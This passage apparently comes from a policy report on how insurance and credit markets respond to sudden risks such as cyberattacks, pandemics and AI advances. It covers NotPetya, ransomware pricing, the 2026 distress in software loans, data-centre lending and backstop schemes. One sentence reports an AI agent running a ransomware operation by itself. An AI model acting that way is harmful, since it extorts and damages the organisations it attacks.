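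The loans reached firms quickly, and firms did not have to buy anything in advance to qualify. Pandemic insurance is now harder to sell because an owner who expects another rescue has less reason to pay a premium. Chubb proposed barring firms that declined its cover from other federal relief, but the Committee doubted that a government would turn them away during a disaster.

### NotPetya and the policies that did not mention hacking

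Ordinary policies mostly didn't cover pandemic losses, but they often covered cyber losses by accident. This unintended cover for losses from hacking or malicious software is called silent cyber cover, and it is the equivalent of silent AI cover. Leung and colleagues trace the industry's concern about it to NotPetya, an attack in June 2017.

Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it destroyed the files permanently. The American drug maker Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers and estimated its losses at about $1.4 billion.

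Merck claimed under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay. The policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, reasoning that the exclusion concerned armed conflict and that insurers had not changed the wording even though states were known to carry out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million of cover was still in dispute. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

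The insurers had relied on an exclusion written for a different danger, much as ISO feared insurers would have to do with pollution exclusions in a pandemic. The settlement also left open what counts as cyber war for insurance purposes. *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance* (2025), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), points out that courts have not settled this question.

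### What Lloyd's required

Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate insurers operate, responded in 2019 by telling its insurers to state in each policy whether they covered cyber losses. Insurers had previously been able to leave this unclear. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other types of cover later.

In August 2022 Lloyd's went further, requiring new exclusions in policies sold specifically as cyber insurance. Policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023 had to exclude war and state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impaired a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. They also had to say whether they covered computers outside the affected country, and how the insurer and customer would decide which state was responsible.

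If a government's hackers release a program that wipes the computers of 40 manufacturers but the country otherwise carries on as normal, a manufacturer's insurer should pay. If the program also stops hospitals and bank payments across the country, the insurer may be able to refuse, even though the manufacturer has suffered the same damage. ISO's 2002 terrorism exclusion was similar in that a shop owner's claim could depend on the damage to other people's buildings.

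The Lloyd's wording protects insurers against some of the largest correlated losses while leaving cover for ordinary attacks in place. But it applies only to attacks by states. A criminal attack or an accident, such as a faulty update from an AI developer, could do as much damage and still be covered.

### The ransomware surge

Ransomware is the best recent test of how insurers respond to a fast change in risk. Criminal gangs moved from demanding small sums from individuals to demanding large sums from companies, hospitals and local governments, and many began to steal data as well as lock it. Claims grew so quickly that some insurers paid out more than they had collected in cyber premiums, according to FDD.

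By the last quarter of 2021, US cyber insurance prices were 130% higher than a year earlier, according to Marsh's index. They rose another 28% over the following year. At those rates, a firm that paid $100,000 in late 2020 would have paid about $294,000 in late 2022. Commercial insurance prices worldwide rose only 13% in the year to late 2021. By Froot and O'Connell's test, insurers had mainly changed their view of cyber risk, because a general loss of capital would have raised other insurance prices much more.

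Customers got less cover for their money. Some insurers that had offered limits of $5 million cut them to between $1 million and $3 million, and others set low sublimits for ransomware. Hospitals, schools and public bodies had particular trouble finding cover. FDD reports that some firms responded by covering their own losses or making no plan to pay for them.

Worldwide cyber premiums roughly doubled across 2021 and 2022, from $6.5 billion to $13.9 billion. US prices nearly tripled from late 2020 to late 2022, so higher prices could account for all of that growth, and insurers may have sold no more protection than before. The comparison is rough because the premium figures are global and the price increase is for the US only.

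Insurers also became stricter about whom they would accept. Ten years earlier, many had judged a customer's security from a questionnaire or a phone call. Now they commonly asked for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and for backups that attackers could not reach. A firm without these protections might get no quote. Firms that wanted cover could meet these demands within months, whether or not doing so made them much safer.

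Competition returned fairly soon because the new prices and conditions made the business profitable again. US prices began to fall in the second quarter of 2023, about 18 months after their fastest rise, and premium growth slowed to under 4% that year. The threat remained, with ransom payments passing $1 billion for the first time in 2023, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis.

This history is more consistent with the calm of 2026 than with a panic. Insurers had heard warnings about ransomware for years, but they changed their terms sharply only after they had paid claims for it. If AI makes attacks more common, the first sign in the cyber insurance market may be a year of heavy claims, followed by a year or two of expensive, scarce cover.

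### How long the cyber market took to grow

By the time ransomware struck, insurers had spent about 20 years building a cyber insurance market with products, customers and claims records. They sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits, according to CSIS. During the 2000s and 2010s, ISO added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to its standard liability forms, and specialist insurers sold separate policies to fill the gap. Large data breaches at companies such as Target, Sony Pictures and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers the claims records they needed to set prices with more confidence.

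Many in the industry now expect AI to follow the same pattern. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, told CSIS's readers, "We are seeing that same playbook applied to AI." On this view, excluding AI from existing policies helps insurers sell separate AI cover, because customers will not buy it if they think they are already covered.

Exclusions alone cannot have created the market for cyber insurance. In the early 2000s, American states began requiring companies to tell customers when their data had been stolen. Notifying customers cost money, which gave companies a reason to buy insurance. The virus exclusion also left a gap in coverage, but no large market grew to fill it. Marsh began offering a pandemic policy in 2018, with Munich Re providing the cover, and found almost no buyers before Covid-19.

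The cyber insurance market also remains small relative to the losses. FDD compares about $3 billion of US insurance claims in 2023 with a White House estimate that cyberattacks cost the economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. The figures are from different years, and some of the costs, such as stolen trade secrets, are hard to insure. Still, insurers seem to pay for only a few per cent of the damage.

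### A federal backstop for cyberattacks

For years, officials in Washington have discussed a public backstop for cyber losses. The Treasury asked for public comments in 2022 and later held workshops with the White House's cyber office. In June 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) published a detailed proposal for Congress to adopt alongside the renewal of the terrorism insurance scheme.

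FDD bases its case on the extra capital that insurers need for correlated losses. It expects that if the government covered the most severe of these losses, cyber insurers would need less capital and could charge less, even in years when the government paid nothing.

The scheme would apply to what FDD calls a small catastrophe, a single incident that costs insurers a large share of their annual premiums. FDD suggests 50% of the whole market's premiums as a possible trigger, which would be $7 billion based on premiums of about $14 billion. Retentions, cost sharing and recoupment would work much as they do in the terrorism scheme, with the surcharges falling on cyber policies. FDD would still exclude war, and it thinks an event costing $50 billion or more would need a separate response from Congress.

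No cyber event so far appears to have reached $7 billion of insured losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and CyberCube put the insured loss at no more than $1.5 billion. Under the trigger, taxpayers would not have paid for any past event, so nobody knows how often the government would have to pay.

Deciding what counts as one incident would be difficult. In late 2021, many unrelated attackers exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software. Their attacks might reach the trigger only if they were counted together. NotPetya and the earlier WannaCry attack both relied partly on the same leaked hacking tool. FDD would let a board of cybersecurity and insurance experts decide after the event. That is more flexible than a fixed definition, but insurers could not be sure in advance that the backstop would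 pay, so it would have less effect on the capital they hold.

FDD admits that the cyber market was not in crisis, unlike the terrorism market in 2001, and that experts may have exaggerated the risk of a huge loss. Private reinsurance for large cyber losses then became much cheaper in 2026, which weakened FDD's argument about everyday prices. The case for the scheme now rests mainly on the possibility of a loss too large for private capital to absorb.

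FDD hoped the cyber backstop would become law as part of the terrorism insurance renewal. That renewal was still unfinished in early December 2026, so the backstop remains a proposal.

### Why cyber cover came back and pandemic cover did not

Insurers could survive the ransomware surge because policies capped each claim and the gangs attacked companies one at a time. A pandemic, by contrast, closes nearly every restaurant in a country in the same week. The NotPetya malware falls between the two, since it spread by itself but missed most of the world's companies.

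NotPetya and CrowdStrike both showed that one piece of code can disable thousands of organisations. Allen therefore overstates the difference between cyber and AI losses in the CSIS paper, arguing that cyber losses are bounded because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a faulty AI model could fail everywhere at once. Ransomware stayed manageable partly because of the cost of labour. William Altman of CyberCube notes that gangs had to pay a team, which "limited how many attacks were worth running".

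AI could weaken that limit. According to CSIS, the security firm Sysdig described in July 2026 the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran by itself after a person chose the target. If such attacks become cheap, criminals could attack small firms that were never worth a team's time, and insurers may face many more claims in the same month. The market took three years to recover after 2020, and it could take longer to recover from a surge like this.

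Customers also need a way to reduce their own risk. FDD finds that timely updates and reliable backups helped firms withstand both NotPetya and ordinary ransomware, so an insurer could reduce both kinds of loss by rewarding the same precautions. By contrast, a restaurant owner in 2020 could not avoid having to close by cleaning more thoroughly. Firms that use AI can check a model's work or stop an agent from moving money without approval, but they cannot repair the model itself. Even familiar precautions may lose some of their value. Gallagher Re found that the time between disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, which leaves little time to install an update.

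Clear wording helps insurers sell cover because they cannot price losses they do not know they have insured. The Lloyd's rules made cyber insurance easier to price by clarifying what policies covered. But clear wording can also keep a loss uninsured. The virus exclusion was clearer than the wording of most policies in the Covid-19 lawsuits, and it left firms without cover. An exclusion leads to a new product only if insurers can survive the loss and customers will pay for the cover.

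Many everyday AI losses look insurable by this standard. If a chatbot misquotes prices or an agent sends a payment to the wrong supplier, the loss is easy to measure and the firm can take precautions. A fault in a model that thousands of firms use looks more like NotPetya, or at worst like a pandemic.

Even cover for everyday losses may take time to spread. After 2021, cyber insurers only had to reprice a product they had been selling for two decades. Insurers that cover AI today are more like those that sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s.

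## How credit could retreat

An AI advance could lead lenders to cut credit because a borrower has lost insurance that its loan requires, or because the borrower's own business now looks less likely to survive. Better AI insurance would help only the borrowers that had lost cover. In 2026 lenders became much warier of software companies, almost entirely because they doubted the companies' own prospects. There is little evidence so far that AI exclusions in insurance policies have led lenders to refuse or withdraw loans.

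### What an insurance clause lets a lender do

A business loan contract contains covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep in addition to paying on time. One usually requires the borrower to carry certain types of insurance, or whatever insurance similar businesses carry. If the cover lapses, the borrower commonly has a few weeks to replace it. After that, the lender can usually refuse to advance more money, charge a higher interest rate or demand full repayment. Many contracts also treat a default on one of the borrower's loans as a default on the others.

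Lenders seldom go that far. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that defaults on American private credit loans, which funds make directly to companies, rose from 0.8% to 1.5% of principal in the third quarter of 2026. About 98% of the increase came from covenant breaches of all kinds, according to *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026). Chris Cessna of Houlihan Lokey told Noto that such a breach "often ends in a waiver or amendment rather than a loss." A clinic that breached a covenant on a $10 million loan might therefore keep the loan and pay an extra half a percentage point in interest, or $50,000 a year.

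An AI exclusion may not breach the covenant. If the contract requires the clinic to carry professional liability insurance, the clinic can argue that it still does, even though its policy no longer pays when an AI tool misreads a scan. A covenant that requires the insurance customary in the trade gets weaker as exclusions spread, since going without AI cover becomes customary. Lenders could close this gap by naming AI in new contracts, but they can't easily rewrite old ones.

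### Commercial property after September 11

American property lenders faced the same problem when insurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2002. Many loan contracts required "all-risk" insurance without mentioning terrorism, and owners and lenders went to court over what the term meant. In a case about Omni hotels, a federal judge in New York ruled in 2004 that the lender could insist on terrorism cover, because the contract also let it ask for other reasonable insurance. A lender with a similar clause might be able to demand AI cover, provided a court found the demand reasonable at the price insurers were charging.

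New projects were hit harder than existing loans. The Real Estate Roundtable, a trade group, reported in September 2002 that a lack of terrorism insurance had delayed or stopped more than $15 billion of property deals in 17 states. The group was lobbying for the federal backstop, and some of those projects might have stalled in a weak economy anyway. Moody's provided less partisan evidence the same month, when it downgraded about $4.5 billion of bonds backed by commercial mortgages because the buildings lacked enough terrorism cover. Most of these bonds depended on one or a few prominent buildings, so a single attack could have caused investors heavy losses.

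Total commercial mortgage debt in the United States grew in 2002, even though lenders cut back on skyscrapers and other likely terrorist targets. They continued to finance suburban shops and warehouses. A credit retreat caused by a lack of AI insurance would probably be uneven too. It would affect hospitals, contractors and other borrowers whose lenders worry about large liability claims before it affected firms that use AI to write marketing copy.

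### Mortgages where home insurers left

Lenders may also keep lending and pass the risk to somebody else. *When Insurers Exit*, by Parinitha Sastry, Ishita Sen and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, examines Florida, where established home insurers left the riskiest areas. The new insurers that replaced them had less capital and customers concentrated in areas exposed to the same hurricanes, and about a fifth became insolvent.

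Homeowners could still get mortgages because the new insurers had good ratings from a smaller rating firm, Demotech. Those ratings satisfied Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The researchers calculated that the new insurers would not have qualified under traditional rating firms' methods. Lenders seem to have understood the danger, since they sold a large share of the exposed loans to Fannie and Freddie. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, serious mortgage delinquencies rose, and Fannie and Freddie bore much of the risk that insurers would fail to pay.

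Someone who looked only at the number of mortgages would have missed all of this. Something similar could happen with AI if lenders accepted policies from small insurers that could not survive a failure at a major model provider. But no equivalent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buys most ordinary business loans. A bank that expects to keep a loan has more reason to check whether the borrower's insurer could pay, and to refuse the loan if the insurer could not.

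### Jaguar Land Rover's uninsured cyberattack

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and stopped making cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them JLR's suppliers.

JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance for the attack. It had been negotiating a policy through the broker Lockton but had not completed it, according to the trade publication The Insurer. The case shows how lenders and a government can respond when a large borrower has an uninsured loss, although it is not an example of insurers retreating, since cyber cover was getting cheaper at the time.

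In late September the British government agreed to guarantee a commercial bank loan to JLR of up to £1.5 billion, repayable over five years. It used an existing scheme run by UK Export Finance, the state's export credit agency. The government promised to repay the bank if JLR did not, but gave JLR no money itself. UK Export Finance normally guarantees up to 80% of such a loan. An 80% guarantee on the full £1.5 billion would leave the bank with £300 million at risk.

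JLR could borrow because it was a large exporter with a rich parent company, Tata Motors, and a good chance of selling cars again within weeks. Its suppliers often had none of these advantages. A small firm that made door panels only for JLR got no guarantee of its own and had to wait for JLR to pay it or start ordering again. If an AI-assisted attack stopped several manufacturers at once, a government that rescued them one at a time would probably reach the small suppliers last.

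### When the borrower's own prospects change

An insured borrower can still become a bad risk. Suppose a lender expects a company to have a 2% chance of defaulting each year, and to lose 40% of the loan if it does. The expected loss is 2% × 40%, or 0.8% of the loan a year, so the lender needs a credit spread of 0.8 percentage points to break even. If a competing AI product raises the company's chance of default to 5% and the lender's loss to 60%, the break-even spread rises to 3 points.

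For the $50 million loan to the contract-software firm in the earlier example, that is a rise from $400,000 to $1.5 million a year. The loss on default rises along with the chance of default because the lender's collateral is mostly the software business itself, which is worth least when it has lost its customers to AI, whereas a factory that burns down still leaves land the lender can sell.

The lender cannot raise the spread on a loan it has already made, so the price of the loan falls. If the loan has four years to run and investors discount future payments at 10% a year, an extra 2.2 percentage points of annual compensation is worth about 7 cents per dollar lent, so an investor would pay about 93 cents for a loan that used to sell for a dollar.

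Sometimes debt stops trading altogether. The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue that debt is easy to trade as long as nobody has a reason to investigate the borrower. Suppose the contract-software firm is worth $200 million, and a new AI model might halve its value. The $50 million loan is safe either way, so a buyer would waste money studying the firm's customers.

If the firm is worth only $80 million, halving its value leaves $40 million, and the lender loses $10 million. If both outcomes are equally likely, the loan is worth $45 million on average. But a lender who has studied the firm and judged it safe will not sell the loan for $45 million. A buyer who has not studied the firm should expect to be offered mainly bad loans, and may bid $40 million or not bid at all. Owners of good loans then keep them, and trading largely stops. On this theory, a capability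 jump can freeze lending to a whole industry before any borrower has missed a payment, because investors now have to work out which firms are safe.

### Software loans in 2026

Private credit funds increased their loans to companies that sell software by subscription from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion, or 19% of their direct loans, by the end of 2025, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Lenders liked these companies because customers renewed their subscriptions year after year.

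At the end of 2025, private credit funds still charged software companies nothing extra for the risk from AI. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) examined business development companies, which are American private credit funds that must publish every loan they hold. Software companies paid roughly the same credit spreads as other borrowers, and spreads had been falling for all of them. About three quarters of the funds' software loans had gone to makers of productivity, automation and similar tools, which AI can replace most directly.

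Loan prices changed within weeks. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, traces the alarm to the launch of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which made investors fear that companies would cancel their software subscriptions and have AI build the software instead. The Star's *AI boom triggers software loan meltdown* (2026) reported that a loan to the data company Cloudera lost seven cents on the dollar in a week. The table tracks leveraged loans, which are tradable loans to companies with heavy debts and weak credit ratings. Its other figures come from Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026), S&P Global, Morningstar's *New Indexes Reveal the Impact of Software on US Leveraged Loans* (2026), a separate Morningstar index report, and Peck and Phillips (2026), in *Stress in the system*.

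| Period in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Four weeks to February 4 | $17.7 billion of US technology loans fell to distressed prices, bringing the total to $46.9 billion |
| February | An index of software loans lost 4.17%, compared with 0.78% for all leveraged loans |
| Mid-March | The median bid for a software loan was 86 cents on the dollar, down from 92.2 cents in February |
| January to June | The software loan index lost 6.3% |
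| October | $131 billion of all leveraged loans traded below 80 cents, and software made up 32% of them |

The fall of about six cents between February and March is close to the seven cents in the worked example. Investors priced software loans roughly as if the expected yearly loss had risen by two percentage points, though some of the discount probably reflected the difficulty of finding buyers. March looks slightly milder in other data. The research firm CreditSights put the average bid at 88.7 cents on March 13, after a small recovery, and Morningstar recorded a 1.36% gain in its software index through March 24.

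New lending nearly stopped, although existing loans continued to trade. CreditSights found that software companies' issuance of new leveraged loans was still dormant in mid-March. The theory of Dang, Gorton and Holmström fits the market for new loans best. Investors could buy an old loan at 86 cents on the dollar, but a company raising new money at that price would have received $86 million for every $100 million it had to repay.

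### AI, interest rates and old debts

These loans had problems besides AI. Private equity firms had bought many software companies with borrowed money when interest rates were near zero. Most leveraged loans have floating rates, so the borrowers' interest bills rose as rates did. Peck and Phillips report that private equity firms own 84% of the stressed software companies. The loans also gave lenders weak protections. CreditSights found that, until recently, software companies had borrowed on looser terms, on average, than other companies.

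The distressed share of the loan index rose from 4.3% at the end of 2025 to 8.3% in October, and problems specific to software account for roughly 1.9 points of that 4-point rise at most. Software made up 12% of the index but 32% of distressed loans. If both shares are by value, about 22% of software loans were distressed, against about 6.4% of all others. If software loans had done no worse than the rest, the share for the whole index would also have been 6.4%. The software-specific part of the rise is smaller if software loans were already doing worse than others in December.

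Even among software loans, AI isn't the only cause of distress. Morgan Stanley analysts said in March that software borrowers had the highest debt relative to earnings, and the lowest earnings relative to interest, of any major sector. A general rise in interest rates would therefore hurt them more than other borrowers. In October, JPMorgan strategists put the total of distressed loans slightly higher, at $139.8 billion, including $54.4 billion in technology. According to 李, in *美国严重不良贷款规模已升至2020年以来最高水平*, they blamed rising bond yields and tighter policy at the US Federal Reserve as well as AI.

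Timing is the best evidence that AI mattered. Software loans fell sharply in price in January and February, just after new AI products appeared, while other loans barely moved. The rate increase that Noto (2026) describes in *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector* did not come until September. Interest rates and old debts explain why the borrowers were fragile, but AI seems to explain why investors noticed when they did. Cyber insurance prices hardly reacted to the advances of 2026. Insurers lose money only when customers make claims, whereas loan investors can lose money as soon as other investors decide the loans are worth less.

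### Few software companies have defaulted

So far, most defaults have happened outside software, despite fears about that industry. The rating firm Fitch, which follows 1,300 private credit borrowers, found that 6.3% had defaulted in the year to August 2026, the highest rate it had recorded. But the rate for software fell from 1.2% in July to 0.6%, the lowest of any industry, while healthcare reached 9.9%, according to 杨 in *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*. Houlihan Lokey also found the most defaults in healthcare, mainly at companies that had borrowed heavily to buy up medical practices.

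The software default rate is based on very few cases. If a fifth of Fitch's borrowers were software companies, 0.6% would be one or two defaults and 1.2% would be three. Fitch defines default broadly, to include extending a loan under stress or adding unpaid interest to the debt, which is why its overall rate is so much higher than Houlihan Lokey's. A low software rate under that definition is good evidence that these borrowers are not yet in much trouble.

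Forecasters disagree about whether this will last. Morgan Stanley predicted that defaults in direct lending would reach 8% as AI disrupted software, although it saw no "material" effect on private credit yet (Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026)). The rating firm KBRA (2026) considers the risk "diffuse and manageable" because most borrowers have the time and money to adapt. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026), JPMorgan expects 4.5% of leveraged loans to default in 2027, up from 1.96% in October 2026. It expects lenders to recover about 36 cents on the dollar. By the earlier formula, the break-even credit spread would rise from about 1.3 percentage points to 2.9.

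The timing of defaults depends largely on when the loans fall due. A company with loyal customers on three-year contracts can keep paying interest long after its prospects have worsened, but it has to refinance when the loan matures. About half of the software and IT loans in one large group of loan pools were due by 2028, according to S&P figures in *美國私有信貸曝險升高 軟體與科技業面臨債務到期潮* (吳, 2026). Defaults may therefore stay low for another year or two even if Morgan Stanley is right.

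### Who could still borrow

The retreat is clearer in new lending than in defaults. Software companies received 15% of direct lending to firms owned by private equity in roughly the first nine months of 2026, down from 22% in 2025, Vukelj reports. Unless total lending grew by nearly half, they also borrowed less in dollars. Most of their 2026 loans came from existing lenders refinancing or extending old debts. A lender may do this to avoid a default, so an extension is weak evidence that anyone would make the company a new loan.

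Lenders treated software companies very differently from one another. They charged Calero, which sells expense-management software, 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate to borrow $350 million because they thought AI might disrupt its business. They provided more than $600 million for the merger of Highspot and Seismic, which make software for sales teams, at 4.75 points above the benchmark. If lenders expected to lose 60% on a default, the 1.75-point gap would compensate them for an annual chance of default 2.9 percentage points higher. They also considered an $800 million loan for Actimize, which makes compliance software for banks, partly because they thought AI would have more difficulty replacing that kind of software.

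Lenders may be getting better at telling vulnerable companies from safe ones, in which case the freeze should keep easing. But the lenders on the Highspot and Seismic loan initially tested the borrower's recurring revenue instead of its profits, a lenient term from the years of easy credit, and AI might take that revenue away. The research firm Octus reported that lenders expected software loans to move towards shorter terms and stricter contracts. A lender that makes a three-year loan instead of a seven-year one can reconsider after fewer doublings of AI capability, much as an insurer can at its annual renewal.

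### Investors who want their money back

Investors in private credit funds can also force the funds to lend less. Many funds sold to individuals let investors withdraw a combined total of about 5% of the fund each quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, requests at ten such funds averaged 10.3% of shares, according to Fitch figures in Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending*. A $10 billion fund in that position would receive requests for $1.03 billion and could pay out $500 million, which it could otherwise have lent. Investors who expect to get only half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more, or to ask earlier.

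Finance researchers Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng think the conditions exist for a run on semi-liquid private credit funds, because the funds' loans are hard to sell and borrowing from banks to pay investors is expensive (*Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory*, Knowledge at Wharton, 2026). Avalos and colleagues add that bad news about one borrower would now affect many funds at once. About 60% of the software lending they studied went to companies that borrowed from at least seven funds, up from less than 10% in 2015.

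Other features limit the damage. Publicly traded funds hold most of these software loans, and their investors can sell their shares but cannot withdraw money from the fund. The funds also have much less debt of their own than banks do. Private credit funds as a whole were also on course to raise a record amount in 2026, according to *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (Randall, 2026). Money was leaving some funds while other investors, perhaps hoping for higher spreads, put more into the industry.

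### Loans for AI data centres

Lenders that worried about software companies were also lending heavily to the AI industry. The consultancy McKinsey expects the world to spend $6.7 trillion on data centres by 2030, and banks and private credit funds will provide much of it. These loans partly offset the risk of the software loans, since an AI advance that ruins a software company may bring more customers to a data centre. But an advance that let models run on far fewer chips could leave data centres half empty. In mid-October, the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell to distressed prices, a warning of how quickly lenders can lose confidence (Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), quoting Reuters).

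Banks are looking for insurers to take some of this risk. With credit risk insurance, a bank pays a premium and the insurer covers an agreed share of the loss if the borrower defaults. HSBC has held early talks with insurers about loans that include data centres, Barclays is exploring cover for more than $10 billion of AI-related debt, and Deutsche Bank has considered a similar deal for €2 billion of project loans, according to Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026). The broker WTW said some credit insurers were approaching the most they are willing to risk on data centres. Such a limit is a mild form of retreat, because an insurer that has reached it will turn down even a safe loan.

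European banks can hold less capital against loans they have insured, but American banks generally cannot. *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans* (Duarte and Johnson, 2026) reports that Marsh wants US regulators to change this and hoped for an answer by the end of the year. Marsh arranges this insurance, so it would gain business from the change.

Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of a $1 billion data centre loan, or $100 million. An insurer agrees to cover 60% of any loss, and regulators let the bank hold only a fifth of the usual capital against the insured part. The bank then needs $40 million for the uninsured part and $12 million for the insured part. The $48 million this frees could support another $480 million of lending. If the borrower defaults and half the loan is lost, the insurer pays $300 million and the bank loses $200 million. But if the insurer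 has failed too, the bank loses the full $500 million, with only $52 million of capital set aside for the loan. The lower capital requirement makes sense only if the insurer is likely to survive the event that ruins the borrower.

Lenders will normally insist that the buildings are insured as well. Naik notes that developers often put data centres on cheap land exposed to tornadoes, floods or drought. If the borrower insures its site through a captive, an insurer owned by its own corporate group, the lender is relying on that group to pay for any damage unless the captive has bought reinsurance.

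### Insurers exposed in three ways

A single AI failure could cause an insurer losses on its liability policies, its loan guarantees and its investments. Consider a hypothetical insurer with $5 billion of capital that never risks more than $500 million on any one type of business. A serious fault at a model provider costs the insurer $400 million in liability claims. The provider loses its customers and stops paying for a data centre, so the insurer loses $500 million on a loan it had guaranteed. The insurer's investments in software and AI loans fall by $300 million. Each loss is within the limit, but together they come to $1.2 billion, or 24% of the insurer's capital.

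In 2008, the insurance group AIG nearly failed in this way. One of its subsidiaries had sold protection on mortgage securities, while its life insurance companies had invested in mortgage securities through a separate lending programme. Both lost heavily when house prices fell, and the US government committed about $180 billion to rescue the group.

Usually, though, different companies play these roles. Life insurers hold most of the private credit that insurers own, while property and casualty insurers sell liability cover and invest mainly in safer bonds. The danger is greatest in large groups that own several kinds of insurer, and at reinsurers that take on risks from all of them. Supervisors could check for this danger by asking each group how much it would lose in total if a particular AI company failed.

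Cyberattacks could also hit lenders directly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in 2024 that nearly a fifth of the cyber incidents it studied affected financial firms, and that smaller American banks lost modest amounts of deposits after attacks. A bank that loses deposits has less to lend. According to Avalos and colleagues, the IMF found in April 2026 that whether private credit funds can meet withdrawals depends heavily on how severe the shock is. An attack on many banks at once could therefore reduce credit even to insured, profitable firms that were not attacked.

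### How governments kept trade credit open in 2020

Governments have stopped this kind of retreat before. Trade credit insurance pays a supplier if a customer goes bankrupt before paying for delivered goods. A toy maker that ships €100,000 of stock to a shop and waits 60 days for payment is in effect lending the shop that money. If the insurer loses confidence in the shop, it can normally cut its cover for future shipments at short notice, and the toy maker may then demand cash in advance. In spring 2020 insurers expected a wave of bankruptcies from Covid-19, and cutting cover could have caused many of them.

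Germany guaranteed up to €30 billion of trade credit insurers' payouts for 2020. In return, the insurers agreed to maintain their cover, gave the government 65% of their premiums and accepted up to €500 million of the losses. If claims had reached €5 billion, the government would have paid €4.5 billion. Britain set up a similar £10 billion reinsurance scheme, which ran until June 2021. There were far fewer bankruptcies than insurers had feared, largely because governments were also paying wages and lending to firms. The schemes were therefore cheap, but nobody knows how well they would have worked if claims had been heavy.

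The German and British schemes worked through existing policies, so suppliers did not have to apply for anything. Britain's earlier scheme, in 2009, had instead offered suppliers extra cover to replace what insurers had cut, and few bought it. The later schemes also started before insurers had withdrawn most of their cover, while the American terrorism backstop arrived nearly a year too late to prevent a gap.

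This kind of support suits temporary shocks. Shops reopened after the lockdowns, and JLR resumed making cars. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, a government could reasonably guarantee loans to manufacturers that expected to recover within months. A guarantee would be a poor way to help the contract-software firm, whose customers have found something cheaper and are not coming back, because it would mostly move the lender's loss to the taxpayer.

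### What would count as a retreat

Falling loan prices and a drop in software's share of new loans don't prove that credit has retreated. If lenders make $100 billion of loans in each of two years, and the amount going to software companies falls from $22 billion to $15 billion, other borrowers receive $7 billion more. Private equity firms may also have bought fewer software companies in 2026 and so asked for fewer loans. To separate these explanations, regulators would need to know how many companies applied for loans, how many were refused and what terms lenders offered. They would also need to compare software companies with others that had similar debts and earnings.

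Bank supervisors could test whether gaps in insurance are restricting credit by matching business loans to the borrowers' insurance renewals. Suppose 1,000 borrowers received an AI exclusion in 2026 and 1,000 similar borrowers did not. If lenders cut or repriced 80 loans in the first group and 75 in the second, the exclusions would have made little difference. If they cut or repriced 200 in the first group and 75 in the second, missing insurance would be restricting credit, and supervisors could check which lenders had specifically asked for AI cover.

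## What public reinsurance for AI catastrophes might look like

The US government has not promised to pay for AI losses, except those from attacks that the Treasury might certify as terrorism. If an AI catastrophe overwhelmed insurers now, Congress would have to improvise relief. Its improvised loans to small firms in 2020 arrived quickly, but the Geneva Association (2026) describes relief after disasters as slow, unpredictable and destabilising for government budgets. Most plans for an AI backstop borrow from a scheme for nuclear power that Congress created in 1957.

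### How the nuclear scheme works

The Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public from reactor accidents. The owner of each nuclear site must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident.

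| Source of money | Most it pays for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion |
| Charges of about $158 million on each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge, if the money still falls short | about $0.8 billion |
| Total | about $16.3 billion |

The total also caps the industry's liability. In return, reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of their legal defences.

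People who propose a similar scheme for AI often describe the federal government as a third layer, though in the nuclear scheme Congress would have to vote for any payment above the liability limit. The Price-Anderson Act names no source for that money. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The limit for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

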